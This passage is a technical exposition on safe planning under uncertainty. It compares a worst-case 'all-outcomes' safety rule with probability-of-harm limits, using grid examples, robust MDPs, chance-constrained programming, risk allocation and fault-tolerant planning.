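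Allowing the unknown probabilities to change at every step makes a planner more cautious. Nilim and El Ghaoui compare two versions of the problem, which they describe as games against nature. In the constant version, nature chooses the probabilities once. In the varying version, it may choose new ones at every step. The worst case in the varying version is at least as bad, by the same monotonicity argument as before, because nature can still keep the same probabilities throughout. They still solve the varying version even when they believe the probabilities are constant, because the constant version seems hard to solve.

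That compromise matters less over long periods. Nilim and El Ghaoui prove that if later costs are discounted by a fixed factor per step, the gap between the two versions shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows. But their result keeps another pessimistic assumption, that the probabilities may be at their worst in every state at once. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) object in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* that this rarely happens in practice.

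### A budget of uncertainty

The same difficulty appeared decades earlier in linear programming, where a planner chooses quantities subject to constraints such as a maximum total weight. Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, required the constraints to hold for every value the uncertain data might take, which in effect sets each uncertain number to its worst value.

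Suppose a cart carries 100 parts, each weighing 1 kilogram, give or take 0.1. Soyster's approach requires a cart that can bear 110 kilograms. The load reaches that weight only if all 100 parts are at their heaviest, and if their weights vary independently, some will almost certainly be lighter than expected.

Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore introduced a *budget of uncertainty*, written Γ. The constraint has to hold only if at most Γ of the uncertain numbers take their worst values together. If Γ is 24.3, for instance, 24 of them may be at their worst and one more may move by 0.3 of its range. They tabulated how large the budget must be to keep the probability of violating a constraint below 1 per cent, provided the errors are independent and as likely to help as to harm:

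| Uncertain numbers in the constraint | Budget needed | Share of the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 33.9 | 17% |

With 100 parts, the cart only has to bear 102.43 kilograms. For long constraints, the budget grows roughly with the square root of the number of uncertain values, because independent errors increasingly cancel out. Short constraints do not benefit, as an example with five values shows. If each is equally likely to be at its best or its worst, all five are at their worst 1 time in 32, or about 3 per cent, so the planner has to guard against that case.

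The saving depends on the errors in the parts' weights being independent. If someone weighed all 100 parts on a scale that reads low, they may all be heavier than recorded, and the cart chosen using the budget will be too weak.

Mannor and colleagues bring the budget into sequential planning by letting the system deviate from its nominal behaviour at most *D* times. (Engineers who limit the number of simultaneous faults in an analysis use a related idea.) When the agent can see each deviation after it happens, the planner only has to add the number of deviations still to come, *d*, to the description of the state. For safety constraints, the recursion becomes

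*V(s, d)* = min over actions *a* of [ max of *V(nominal outcome, d)* and *V(s′, d − 1)* for every alternative outcome *s′* ]

with *V(s, d)* = 1 in fail states, and with only the nominal outcome counting once *d* is 0.

On the grid without a stop action, limiting the agent to one drift makes the centre and the four cells beside it safe. A move from the centre towards the goal at (3,4) may still end in the corner (2,4), but the agent has then used its only drift and can step down to the goal. The planner can therefore guarantee that the agent stays safe and reaches the goal, which was impossible with unlimited drifting. A budget of two drifts does not help, because the second drift can push the agent from the corner onto the edge, so again no cell is safe.

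Mannor and colleagues also give a formula for choosing *D* when the deviations are independent. If each of 100 steps has a 1 per cent chance of deviating, there is at least a 99 per cent chance of no more than five deviations. Their planner uses no probabilities once *D* is fixed, but justifying the choice of *D* requires them. The guarantee also becomes weaker, because a sixth deviation now counts as unforeseen.

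Removing impossible combinations can make planning much harder. Mannor and colleagues consider another version of their model, in which nature decides in advance which states will deviate and the agent cannot react to the deviations. They prove that this version is *NP-hard*, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. It stays NP-hard even when each state's uncertainty set is only a line segment between two points. Treating every step as independent is therefore partly a matter of convenience, and it rules out actions the agent could otherwise take.

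### Outcome sets that are too large

Planners often work with an approximate outcome set. If the approximation includes every true outcome, the rule remains *sound*, meaning it never permits an action it would forbid under the exact set. But by the monotonicity argument, each false outcome can remove permitted actions and can never add any.

In *Complete and Optimal Robust Planning Against Nature*, Chrpa and Karpas measure this loss in problems where the surroundings change on their own. In one, an underwater robot has to collect samples on both sides of a shipping lane, and a ship that hits the robot may destroy it. After each of the robot's actions, nature may carry out any finite sequence of events, such as ship movements. Chrpa and Karpas look for a *robust plan*, a fixed sequence of actions that works whatever nature does.

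Their earlier method used *delete relaxation*, which assumes that an event can make new facts true but never makes an old fact false. A ship that has fuel therefore still has it after every move. If the ship actually has fuel for only three moves, it cannot reach the bottom row of the map, and the robot can safely cross there. But under delete relaxation the ship never runs out of fuel and can reach that row, so the planner rules out the crossing.

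Chrpa and Karpas compared the shortcut with exact methods on six tasks with limited fuel and six in which dogs on leashes of fixed length may bite the agent. The shortcut classified all twelve tasks as unsolvable, but nine had solutions. Chrpa and Karpas designed these tasks to expose this weakness, so the error rate is little evidence of how the shortcut performs on planning problems in general. On their older benchmarks, the shortcut had solved every solvable task, and its plans matched those of the exact methods in quality.

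The exact answer can take a long time to compute. Chrpa and Karpas prove that deciding whether nature can change a given variable is, in general, as hard as classical planning. On the largest fuel task, the shortcut gave its wrong answer in less than a tenth of a second, while the faster exact method took between 97 and 119 seconds. On the two largest tasks of the original underwater benchmark, however, the exact methods were faster, taking 130 to 157 seconds while the shortcut took 438 to 650, mainly because the shortcut repeated many unnecessary checks.

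The faster exact method combines two estimates. A pessimistic one finds everything nature might be able to change, and an optimistic one finds some of the things it certainly can change. The planner runs the slow check only on variables where the estimates differ. In the largest household robot task, they never differed, so the planner ran no slow checks, while the method without the estimates ran more than 30,000.

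Uncertain probabilities raise a similar problem. If a designer gives each probability its own interval, the resulting set of distributions can include combinations that the data make very unlikely. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that such intervals can describe statistical uncertainty poorly and lead to very conservative policies. They prefer to include only distributions under which the observed data are reasonably likely.

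### Not knowing the state or the model

So far the agent has known which state it is in. If it knows only that it is in one of the states in a set *B*, an action has to pass the test in all of them:

*allowed(B)* = the actions that belong to *allowed(s)* for every *s* in *B*

This set can be empty even when each state has a permitted action. On the grid without a stop, the one-step test permits only a move down from (2,3) and only a move up from (4,3). An agent that cannot tell these two cells apart therefore has no permitted move.

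Uncertainty about the model has the same effect. Moldovan and Abbeel describe an agent that can travel from its starting point to a place B. The agent considers two models equally likely. In one, the way back from B leads through U, and in the other, through L. Both models have a way back, but an agent at B would not know which one to take. They conclude that a single return policy has to work across the models, and that going to B is therefore unsafe.

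If the agent can get the evidence it needs to exclude the harmful model only by trying the action, the rule forbids the action permanently. To avoid this, the agent must be able to learn about the action by other means, such as looking at the place from a distance. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore do not treat the agent's uncertainty about different states as independent, even though independence would make the computation easier. What the agent sees in one place must be able to change its beliefs about untried actions in other places.

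In their framework, an exploration policy is safe at level δ if an agent recalled at a random time can return home with probability at least δ. A level of 1 corresponds to the all-outcomes rule. They tested the idea in small simulated landscapes of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The robot can drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares next to it. In one landscape, a move that first looked unsafe turned out to be safe once the robot had seen more of the map from elsewhere. In another, moving east would cut off the way home for only one of the five possible heights of an unseen square. At level 1 the robot did not make that move, although there was much more to discover in the east.

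Their larger test simulated a rover on an area of Mars measuring 2 kilometres by 1. The rover could not climb slopes steeper than 5 degrees, so it could get trapped in a crater. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell over 15,000 steps:

| Required probability of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
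| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| no requirement | 3,214 |

At level 1, safe exploration was impossible. The model described each height by a bell curve, which excludes no height completely, so the rover could never be certain that a slope was passable. But some caution did help the rover explore on this one map. The rover with no safety requirement learned least of all, because it soon got stuck in a crater.

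Moldovan and Abbeel also prove a hardness result. They translate a logical formula into a map in which the agent can leave certain places only if particular parts of the formula are true, and the agent does not know which parts are true. The agent has some chance of getting home exactly when some assignment of truth values satisfies the formula, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard NP-hard problem. They state the theorem as the hardness of deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists. But an agent that stays at home is always safe, so the construction only shows that it is hard to check one particular policy, which leaves home. The construction also depends only on whether the chance of return is above zero, so it does not show how hard the problem is at level 1.

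To avoid the hard problem, their planner uses a stricter condition that it can check efficiently, but this makes it even more cautious. In the landscape with the unseen square, the condition doubles the estimated chance of getting trapped, from 0.2 to 0.4. The robot therefore goes east only if the required level is 0.6 or lower, although the true probability of being able to return is 0.8.

### When the rule permits no action

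Sometimes every option, including doing nothing, has a foreseeable outcome that violates a constraint. This can happen to a robot in a dense crowd if it predicts too wide a range of movements for the people around it. The all-outcomes rule then rejects every option and provides no way to choose between them.

One response is to refuse the task. This always works in Weld and Etzioni's setting, because only the agent changes the world, so doing nothing creates no new violation. Tumato refuses earlier, by producing no policy, so the developer knows something is wrong before the robot moves and can add a brake or correct the model. A helicopter already in the air cannot safely refuse, because it falls if its planner returns no command.

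The alternative is to look for the plan that breaks the constraints least. Vermaelen and Holvoet contrast Tumato with work by Tumova and colleagues, whose methods handle conflicting requirements by finding the least-violating strategy. Such a planner always has an answer, but somebody has to define what "least" means. The inner corner (2,2) of the grid, without a stop action, shows why this matters:

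| Move | Foreseeable outcomes | Outcomes on the unsafe edge |
|---|---|---|
| Right | (2,3), (1,3), (3,3) | (1,3) |
| Down | (3,2), (3,1), (3,3) | (3,1) |
| Up | (1,2), (1,1), (1,3) | all three |
| Left | (2,1), (1,1), (3,1) | all three |

Moving right is better than moving up, because the only bad outcome of moving right is also an outcome of moving up, which has two more bad outcomes and no good one. The planner can determine this without probabilities. But if it counts bad outcomes, moving right and moving down are equal.

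Ranking the constraints by severity can break the tie. Suppose there is a staircase beyond the top edge and a wall beyond the left edge. Moving right risks a fall, while moving down risks a bump, so the agent should move down. To handle this, the recursion for safe states only has to give worse fail states higher values, for example 1 for the wall and 2 for the staircase. Safe states keep the value 0, so the ranking takes effect only where the original rule permits no action.

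Ranking safety violations by severity still lets very unlikely outcomes rule out actions at each level of severity. An agent that ranks falls as worse than bumps will accept a guaranteed bump to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a fall. Vermaelen and Holvoet mention priorities among safety rules only as future work for Tumato, along with possibly letting a robot pass through less safe states on its way back to safety. They caution that any such trade-off needs careful examination.

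During development, a planner that always returns the least bad plan can also hide that no safe policy exists. A developer can avoid this by having the planner refuse to return an unsafe plan at the design stage and keeping the ranking for emergencies in operation, when refusing is no longer safe.

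## How the rule compares with a limit on the probability of harm

When the all-outcomes rule leaves a planner with too little freedom, the designer can use a risk threshold instead. If ε is the largest acceptable probability of violating a constraint, the planner may use a plan π when

P(π leads to a fail state) ≤ ε

Among the plans that pass, it chooses the cheapest, or the one that does most for the goal.

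### From heating oil to planners

The idea of limiting the probability of harm came out of dissatisfaction with worst-case planning. In the 1950s, Standard Oil of New Jersey needed a schedule for making, storing and distributing heating oil, but demand depended on the weather. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958) worked out a method in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*. A later survey by Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, describes the first model as a game against nature, the same kind of calculation that the all-outcomes rule requires. That model unrealistically assumed the weather had a "clairvoyant malevolence."

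The company's policy was to meet all demand, but in some winters demand would exceed what it could supply under any plan, as had already happened several times. A constraint that had to hold in every case would also have had no solution. The planners therefore wanted to express a policy as a rule that holds almost all the time.

Charnes and Cooper presented the general method in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). Their *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963) showed that, under certain conditions, a planner can replace such a problem with one that contains no random quantities. Suppose that demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 10. A company then needs a stock of 116.4 units to have a 95 per cent probability of meeting demand, and 123.3 units for 99 per cent. No finite stock satisfies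 the all-outcomes rule, because a normal distribution has no upper limit.

The method had critics within operations research. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981) compared it with models that also include what the decision-maker does once the uncertain quantity is known, and called it "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". A chance constraint on the oil stock treats a shortage of one barrel the same as a shortage of thousands, and it leaves out what the company would pay to cover the shortage. But the all-outcomes rule also ignores the size of a violation, so this criticism is no reason to prefer it.

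In *Epsilon-Safe Planning*, Goldman and Boddy (1994) proposed that the user choose a threshold ε and the planner look for a plan that reaches the goal with a probability of at least 1 − ε. They placed this method between the two kinds of planner in use at the time. Conditional planners listed the possible outcomes of each action without their probabilities and planned for all of them, while decision-theoretic planners maximised expected utility. Goldman and Boddy agreed that maximising utility is ideally right, but pointed out that nobody could turn a planner's goals into utilities without human help. Engineers of risky systems face the same difficulty and often specify a maximum failure rate instead.

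Goldman and Boddy also expected the threshold to make planning easier. Their planner works on the most probable unfinished branch first, adds up the probabilities of the branches that reach the goal, and stops when the total reaches 1 − ε. It leaves the remaining branches without a plan, whereas Tumato requires an entry for every valid state. Their ε limits the probability of missing the goal in any way, even a harmless one, while a safety threshold limits only the probability of violating the constraints.

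### A threshold of zero

For an action with finitely many outcomes, the probability of entering a fail state is the sum of the probabilities of the outcomes that violate the constraints. Because probabilities are never negative, this sum is zero only if each of those outcomes has probability zero. A threshold of zero therefore permits an action exactly when every outcome with positive probability satisfies the constraints, which is the all-outcomes rule applied to the set of all outcomes with positive probability.

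The same holds for whole runs. Any sequence of possible outcomes that ends in a fail state has a positive probability, because that probability is the product of the positive probabilities of each outcome. A policy with no chance of ever failing must therefore avoid the fail states whichever outcomes occur, which is the definition of lasting safety.

With infinitely many outcomes, the all-outcomes rule can differ from a probability threshold of zero. Suppose a robot stops at a random point along a metre of track, and one exact point is a fail state. The probability of stopping there is zero, so a threshold of zero permits the stop, while the all-outcomes rule forbids it. In practice, a threshold of zero is more often too strict. There is often no plan that meets it, as with the helicopter that a gust could always crash, and Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for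 Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, conclude that a vehicle's passengers have to accept some risk.

### The grid with probabilities

Suppose that each move on the grid has a 90 per cent chance of going as intended and a 5 per cent chance of drifting to each side. An agent at (3,2) follows the fixed plan "right, right", which should take it to the goal at (3,4).

The first move is safe wherever it ends. The second is dangerous only if the agent has already drifted. From (2,3), a second drift upwards ends in (1,4), and from (4,3), a second drift downwards ends in (5,4). The probability of failure is therefore

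2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.005

or 0.5 per cent. A threshold of 1 per cent permits the plan. The all-outcomes rule forbids it, because two of the nine possible sequences of outcomes end on the edge.

An agent that can see its position doesn't need to take this risk. It can move right, then choose its second move by where it lands: right from the centre, down from (2,3) or up from (4,3). This policy cannot fail within two moves, and it has the same 81.5 per cent chance of ending at the goal as the fixed plan. Over two moves, the threshold therefore helps only an agent that can't see its position or can't change its plan.

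An agent that can see also benefits from a probability limit over longer runs. Without a stop action, the grid has no safe cell, so no policy satisfies the all-outcomes rule indefinitely. But an agent that starts in the centre and always heads back towards it survives for 440 moves on average. Under a threshold of 1 per cent, it may make up to five moves starting from the centre, since the smallest achievable risk is 0.99 per cent for five moves and 1.33 per cent for six.

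### Limits per step and per mission

Small risks add up when the agent takes them repeatedly. If it carries out "right, right" 200 times, always from (3,2) and with independent drifts, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Each run meets the 1 per cent limit, but the whole series is more likely than not to include a failure. To keep the total risk over all 200 runs below 1 per cent, each run would need a risk of about 0.005 per cent, a hundredth of the plan's risk per run.

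A designer therefore has to specify whether the limit applies to each move or to the whole plan. A 1 per cent limit on each move is as strict on this grid as the one-step test, because any move that can end on the edge does so with a probability of at least 5 per cent. It forbids moving right from (2,3), which a 1 per cent limit on the whole plan permits. On long tasks, however, the limit per move is looser, because a hundred moves with an independent risk of 1 per cent each have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one failure.

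Setting a limit per mission doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still decide where one mission ends and the next begins. A robot could stay within its limit on every mission and still be almost certain to hurt someone within a year. Philosophers know this difficulty from an argument about two skiers.

Under the all-outcomes rule, the risk of harm from listed outcomes does not build up over repeated runs, because it is zero in each run. The risk from unforeseen outcomes still does. If each run has a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful event that is not on the list, the chance of at least one such event in 200 runs is about 2 per cent.

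### Dividing a mission's limit among its steps

Calculating the exact risk of a whole mission is often hard, so planners commonly work with an upper bound. Boole's inequality states that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. A planner can therefore give each step *i* a share δᵢ of the limit, with

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ ≤ ε

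If the probability of harm at each step stays within that step's share of ε, the probability of harm over the whole mission stays within ε. Control engineers still use this method, for example in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026).

Equal shares are the simplest choice, but they waste much of the allowance. Suppose a mission has ten steps and a total risk limit of 1 per cent, so each step gets 0.1 per cent. Nine steps cross open floor with a risk of 0.01 per cent each, and one passes through a narrow doorway with a risk of 0.5 per cent. The doorway exceeds its share, so the planner rejects the route, although the total risk is at most 0.59 per cent.

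In 2008, Ono and Williams proposed letting the planner choose the shares along with the actions, an approach they called *risk allocation*. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) describes their iterative version. The planner starts with a plan in which every step stays within its share. It then takes risk from the steps that use much less than their share, gives it to the steps that have reached theirs, and plans again. This method cannot find that first plan, so the 2018 paper changes it to give the spare risk to steps that exceed their share.

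The gain from iterative allocation can be large. In a simulation from *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), the true risk was far below the allocated risk with equal shares, but close to it at every step with iterative allocation.

Ono and colleagues use risk allocation in a planner for small personal aircraft. In their example, passengers want to fly from Provincetown to Bedford by way of a scenic area. They accept a 1 per cent chance of missing the sightseeing or the destination, but only a 0.0001 per cent chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. Separate limits let the user state which failures matter more without assigning a numerical penalty to any of them.

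A planner can also divide the limit among obstacles. Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2017), in *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty*, consider a robot whose sensors locate obstacles only roughly. For each obstacle they compute a *shadow*, a region that contains the whole obstacle with probability at least 1 − εᵢ. If the robot's path avoids every shadow, its risk of collision is at most the sum of the εᵢ. In one of their scenes, they could not certify a path as safe using equal shares of the limit, but they could using shares fitted to each obstacle, because distant obstacles need almost none of the limit.

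Boole's inequality overstates the risk when a run can fail at several steps. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related bound, the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, which counts a run ten times if it stays in a forbidden area for ten steps. If the first failure ends the run, each failed run counts only once and the bound is exact.

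Even with good bounds, a limit on a whole mission is harder to plan with than the all-outcomes rule. Under the rule, the actions permitted in a safe state are the same whatever the agent does elsewhere. Under a mission limit, whether the agent may take a 5 per cent risk in one state depends on how likely it is to get there and on the risks it would take in every other branch of its policy. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) cites a proof that finding the best policy under such a limit is NP-complete if the agent cannot choose actions at random. Its planner instead checks a stricter condition on each sequence of states and actions separately. If every sequence passes, the policy meets the limit. On problems small enough to solve exactly, the stricter condition reduced the reward by a few per cent on average.

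Ayton and Williams also find a fixed limit too crude. They imagine an underwater vehicle collecting samples in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa. With a low limit, the vehicle stays away from obstacles even if the most interesting samples lie beside them, while with a high limit it goes close to obstacles for samples that are worth only slightly more. They therefore let the permitted risk grow with the expected reward, but more slowly as the reward increases. Somebody then has to decide how much risk a given reward justifies, which brings back some of the weighing of harm against benefit that a threshold was meant to avoid.

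### Where the probabilities come from

A limit on the probability of harm is only as reliable as the probability estimates used to apply it. On the grid, the risk of "right, right" is 2*d*² if the agent drifts to each side with probability *d*. The plan meets a limit of 1 per cent if *d* is below about 7 per cent. If *d* is actually 10 per cent, the risk is 2 per cent, twice the limit.

Rare failures are especially hard to measure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an aircraft enters a storm or no-fly zone on fewer than one flight in a million, a tester would need about 3 million independent flights with no such event. Designers usually have to calculate such probabilities from a model, and the result depends on the model's assumptions.

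Independence is the most tempting of these assumptions. Goldman and Boddy give the example of a skier who can drive to either of two resorts, Snowbird or Park City. There is a 10 per cent chance of a blizzard. Each road has a 10 per cent chance of being clear in a blizzard and a 99.9 per cent chance otherwise, so each is blocked about 9.1 per cent of the time. A planner that treats the roads as independent calculates a 0.8 per cent chance that both are blocked. The true figure is 8.1 per cent, because a blizzard usually blocks both. With ε set to 1 per cent, the planner would accept "try Snowbird, then Park City", which fails about eight times as often as the limit allows.

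When a planner uses a limit on the probability of harm, a mistake can lead it to treat a likely combination of outcomes as negligible. Under the all-outcomes rule, the same mistake only makes the planner over-cautious.

Goldman and Boddy's remedy is to build a model of the dependencies alongside the plan. The planner can then infer that a blocked road to Snowbird makes a blocked road to Park City more likely, and it may add a step where the skier listens to the weather report first. This works only for common causes that somebody has thought to include in the model.

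Another remedy is to require the limit to hold for every probability in a plausible range, using the uncertainty sets of robust Markov decision processes. If the drift to each side has a probability of between 3 and 8 per cent, the worst-case risk of "right, right" is 1.28 per cent, so a limit of 1 per cent rules it out. This removes the need for exact probabilities but brings back some of the conservatism that the threshold was supposed to remove.

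Searching for a good plan makes errors in the model more harmful. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models that predict the effects of actions, that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. If a planner compares thousands of plans, those whose risk it has underestimated are the most likely to meet the limit on the probability of harm and look efficient. The all-outcomes rule has the same problem, because an action with a bad outcome missing from the planner's list looks safe and may well be the fastest way to the goal.

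### Safe on average, reckless in some cases

A policy can keep the overall probability of harm within a limit while taking risks that its designer would never accept at the moment the agent takes them. Suppose an agent on the grid can see its position but still follows "right, right". In nine runs out of ten, it arrives in the centre and its second move carries no risk. In the tenth, it can see that it is beside the edge, but it moves right anyway, with a 5 per cent chance of failure. The overall probability of failure is 0.5 per cent, so a limit of 1 per cent permits the policy.

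Axelrod and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin. On heads, the robot takes a path with a collision risk of 1.5ε, and on tails, one with a risk of 0.5ε. The average risk equals the limit, ε, so the policy passes, even though half the time the robot takes a path already known to exceed the limit. Random noise in the sensors can have the same effect as the coin. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) looks for its solution among such random mixtures of policies, which let a planner use exactly the amount of risk it is allowed.

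Axelrod and colleagues therefore define *policy safety*, which requires that

P(collision | π, *O*) ≤ ε for every sequence of observations *O*

In 1972, Charnes and colleagues had already drawn the underlying distinction between constraints on the total probability and constraints on the probability given what the decision-maker has observed. Policy safety is in effect an all-outcomes rule for observations, because it rules out a policy if any possible sequence of observations leaves too much risk. If the agent on the grid has to keep the risk within 1 per cent after seeing where its first move ended, it must turn back from (2,3), and it loses nothing by doing so.

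Replanning can break a limit in a different way. In another example from Axelrod and colleagues, a robot with a limit of 30 per cent chooses a path past three obstacles, with collision risks of 20, 5 and 5 per cent. It gets past the first. It then switches to a shorter path, on which the other two obstacles have risks of 20 and 10 per cent. The robot is always following a path with a risk of no more than 30 per cent, but the total risk of the trip can reach

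0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44

(The conference version of the paper gives 51 per cent and the journal version more than 65, but neither follows from the risks printed for the obstacles.)

To prevent this, Axelrod and colleagues also count the risk the robot has already taken. They call a policy *absolutely safe* if, at every moment, that risk plus the risk of the remaining path is at most ε. After the first obstacle, the robot has used 20 of its 30 points. It may continue on the original path, which adds 10, but it may not switch to one that adds 30. They prove that absolute safety implies policy safety, and that the two are equivalent if the robot's observations might stop at any time. Absolute safety is stricter because the robot must always have an acceptable path available and cannot rely on learning something later. It is also easier to check, whereas Axelrod and colleagues know of no efficient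 way to verify policy safety.

If past risk counts toward the limit, the limit may allow only one of two robots in the same place with the same path ahead to continue, because the other took more risk on the way. That earlier risk can no longer harm the robot, but if the robot ignores it, the limit no longer caps the share of trips that end in a collision.

*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2024) identifies a related flaw in planners that enforce an averaged constraint only from the start of the plan. Such a planner plans as if the constraint will never be enforced again, but the robot will replan under the same constraint at the next step. The planner may therefore choose its first action to set up later moves that the constraint will forbid. The paper's planner applies the constraint at every later point it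 considers and removes the dangerous actions from its search.

### Policies that give up on safety

Under a limit on the probability of harm, the planner minimises cost among the plans that stay within the limit. If failing costs less than succeeding, the planner can reduce cost by deliberately failing, up to that limit.

In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) show this with two actions. One costs nothing and always ends in failure. The other costs 1 and is safe half the time. If the required probability of safety is 25 per cent, the lowest-cost policy chooses each action with equal probability. It meets the requirement exactly, at an average cost of 0.5, by taking the action that always fails in half of all runs. Always taking the second action would double both the cost and the probability of safety.

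Whether this is a fault depends on the constraint. If a building's temperature rises from 23 to 26 degrees on a few summer days, the energy saved may justify it. But when an aircraft crashes, the fuel it didn't burn is of no benefit to the airline, and Schmid and colleagues argue that such savings should not enter the calculation.

They fix this by minimising only the cost of safe runs. On its own, this change would let the planner lower its average cost by turning high-cost safe runs into failures. They therefore also let the planner leave high-cost safe runs out of the cost, provided that it doesn't count them towards the required probability of safety. In the example with two actions, always taking the second action is then as good as tossing the coin, and a further calculation picks the safest of the equally good policies.

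Schmid and colleagues tested the repair on a simulated delivery robot that had to reach a target within 15 steps, without touching an obstacle, in about 60 per cent of runs. Costs measure how much the robot drove, averaged over 1,000 simulations:

| Environment | Standard method, successful runs | Standard method, failed runs | Repaired method, successful runs | Repaired method, failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
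| Simple | 16.38 | 0.96 | 16.23 | 6.85 |
| Simple with a slit | 16.23 | 0.68 | 14.31 | 6.75 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 0.72 | 12.63 | 6.83 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 0.73 | 7.04 | 4.10 |

Under the standard method, failed runs had almost zero cost because the robot mostly stayed near its starting point. It used its permitted failures to skip deliveries and took long, careful routes on the remaining runs. Under the repaired method, the robot failed while attempting deliveries, for example by cutting close to an obstacle, and its successful runs had lower costs than the standard method's in all four environments.

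Failures here include not arriving, and the standard robot mostly failed by giving up on its errand rather than by hitting something. With the repair, more of the failures may be collisions, which could be worse if the obstacles are people. A designer who cares about collisions would need a separate, stricter limit for them, like the one the passengers set for the storm in Ono and colleagues' paper. The allowed failure rate was also unusually high, at 40 per cent. With a limit of 0.1 per cent, a policy could give up in at most one run in a thousand.

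Unlike a limit on the probability of harm, the all-outcomes rule allows no foreseeable chance of violating a constraint. A planner may still choose a policy that does nothing useful, but it cannot accept such a chance to save money.

### What each rule needs and guarantees

| | All-outcomes rule | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer must supply | a list of the possible outcomes of each action | the probabilities of the outcomes, how they depend on each other, a limit, and the period it covers |
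| Guarantee if this information is right | no violation, however long the agent operates | a violation in at most a share ε of the periods covered |
| Effect of too much pessimism | false outcomes remove useful actions | overstated probabilities remove useful plans |
| Effect of too much optimism | a missing outcome can cause violations at any rate | the true risk exceeds ε |
| What decides whether an action is permitted | the current state | the whole policy and, if the agent keeps an account, the risk already taken |

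A designer who can't estimate the probability of each outcome may still be able to bound the total probability of the outcomes left off the list. Suppose this total is at most δ at every step, whatever has happened before. A policy that satisfies the all-outcomes rule can violate a constraint only after an unlisted outcome, so by Boole's inequality its risk over *n* steps is at most *n*δ. If δ is one in 10,000, a mission of 100 steps has a risk of at most 1 per cent. The shadows of Axelrod and colleagues use this principle, as do methods that build outcome sets from samples or calibrate them statistically.

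The bound can overstate the risk because it counts every unlisted outcome as a disaster. If the designer of the grid lists only the intended moves, the plan "right, right" satisfies the all-outcomes rule. Each of its two moves drifts 10 per cent of the time, so the bound on the plan's risk is 20 per cent. The true risk is 0.5 per cent, because most drifts do no harm.

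## Methods for deciding which outcomes count as foreseeable

The all-outcomes rule protects only against outcomes in the outcome set, so its guarantee is only as good as the method that produced the set. A designer can build the set by asking experts, capping the number of faults, ignoring improbable outcomes, drawing samples, calibrating predictions against data, or keeping several complete models of the world.

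### Lists from experts and from operation

Tumato relies on people to write the list. Vermaelen and Holvoet suggest that experts name an action's alternative outcomes, or that the developer adds outcomes seen after the robot has run for an extended period. Experts have the advantage that they can list an outcome before it happens. A developer can expect somebody to block a workstation one day, even if nobody has done so yet. (For cars and nuclear plants, laws and industrial standards also affect the list.)

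A designer could use operating records to roughly estimate the total probability of the outcomes left off the list. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing. If *n* independent trials have produced *n*₁ kinds of outcome exactly once each, the next trial has a probability of about *n*₁/*n* of producing a kind not seen before. So if a robot has made 10,000 drives and four kinds of outcome occurred only once, the chance of something new on the next drive is about 0.04 per cent. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, so it no longer applies if the factory lays a new floor.

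A robot that learns from operation also has no protection against an outcome the first time it occurs, which may be after many drives. An outcome that occurs on average once in 10,000 drives has a 37 per cent chance of not occurring in the first 10,000.

Developers also have a reason to keep the list short, because one addition too many may leave the robot without a policy.

### Plans that tolerate a limited number of faults

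A designer may know that any action can fail but think it unlikely that many will fail in the same run. Jensen, Veloso and Bryant (2004) turn this belief into a planning problem in *Fault Tolerant Planning*. They treat every alternative outcome of an action as a failure, and call a plan *n-fault tolerant* if it reaches the goal in every run with at most *n* failures. They compare this to a twin-engine aircraft, which can recover from the failure of one engine but perhaps not of both.

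As with Mannor and colleagues' budget of deviations, the planner adds a fault counter to the state and considers only nominal outcomes after *n* faults. Any method that plans for every outcome can then solve the enlarged problem.

*Fault Tolerant Planning* (Domshlak, 2013) gives the example of a robot that has to drive from x1 to x5. The roads from x1 to x2 and from x1 to x3 are safe. The roads from x2 and x3 to x4, and from x4 to x5, can puncture a tyre, and a puncture may stop the robot before it makes any progress along that road. There is one spare tyre at x2 and another at x3.

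| Punctures to tolerate | Plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | drive to x3, x4 and x5 |
| 1 | take the same route, but pick up the spare at x3 |
| 2 | fetch the spare at x2, return to x1, pick up the other spare at x3, then drive on |
| 3 or more | none, because three punctures in a row can use up both spares and strand the robot |

Without a limit on punctures, no plan can guarantee that the robot arrives. Domshlak tested 30 larger tasks of this kind, on grids with ten spare tyres placed at random. Only one had a plan that covered every outcome, but many had plans that tolerated one, two or four punctures.

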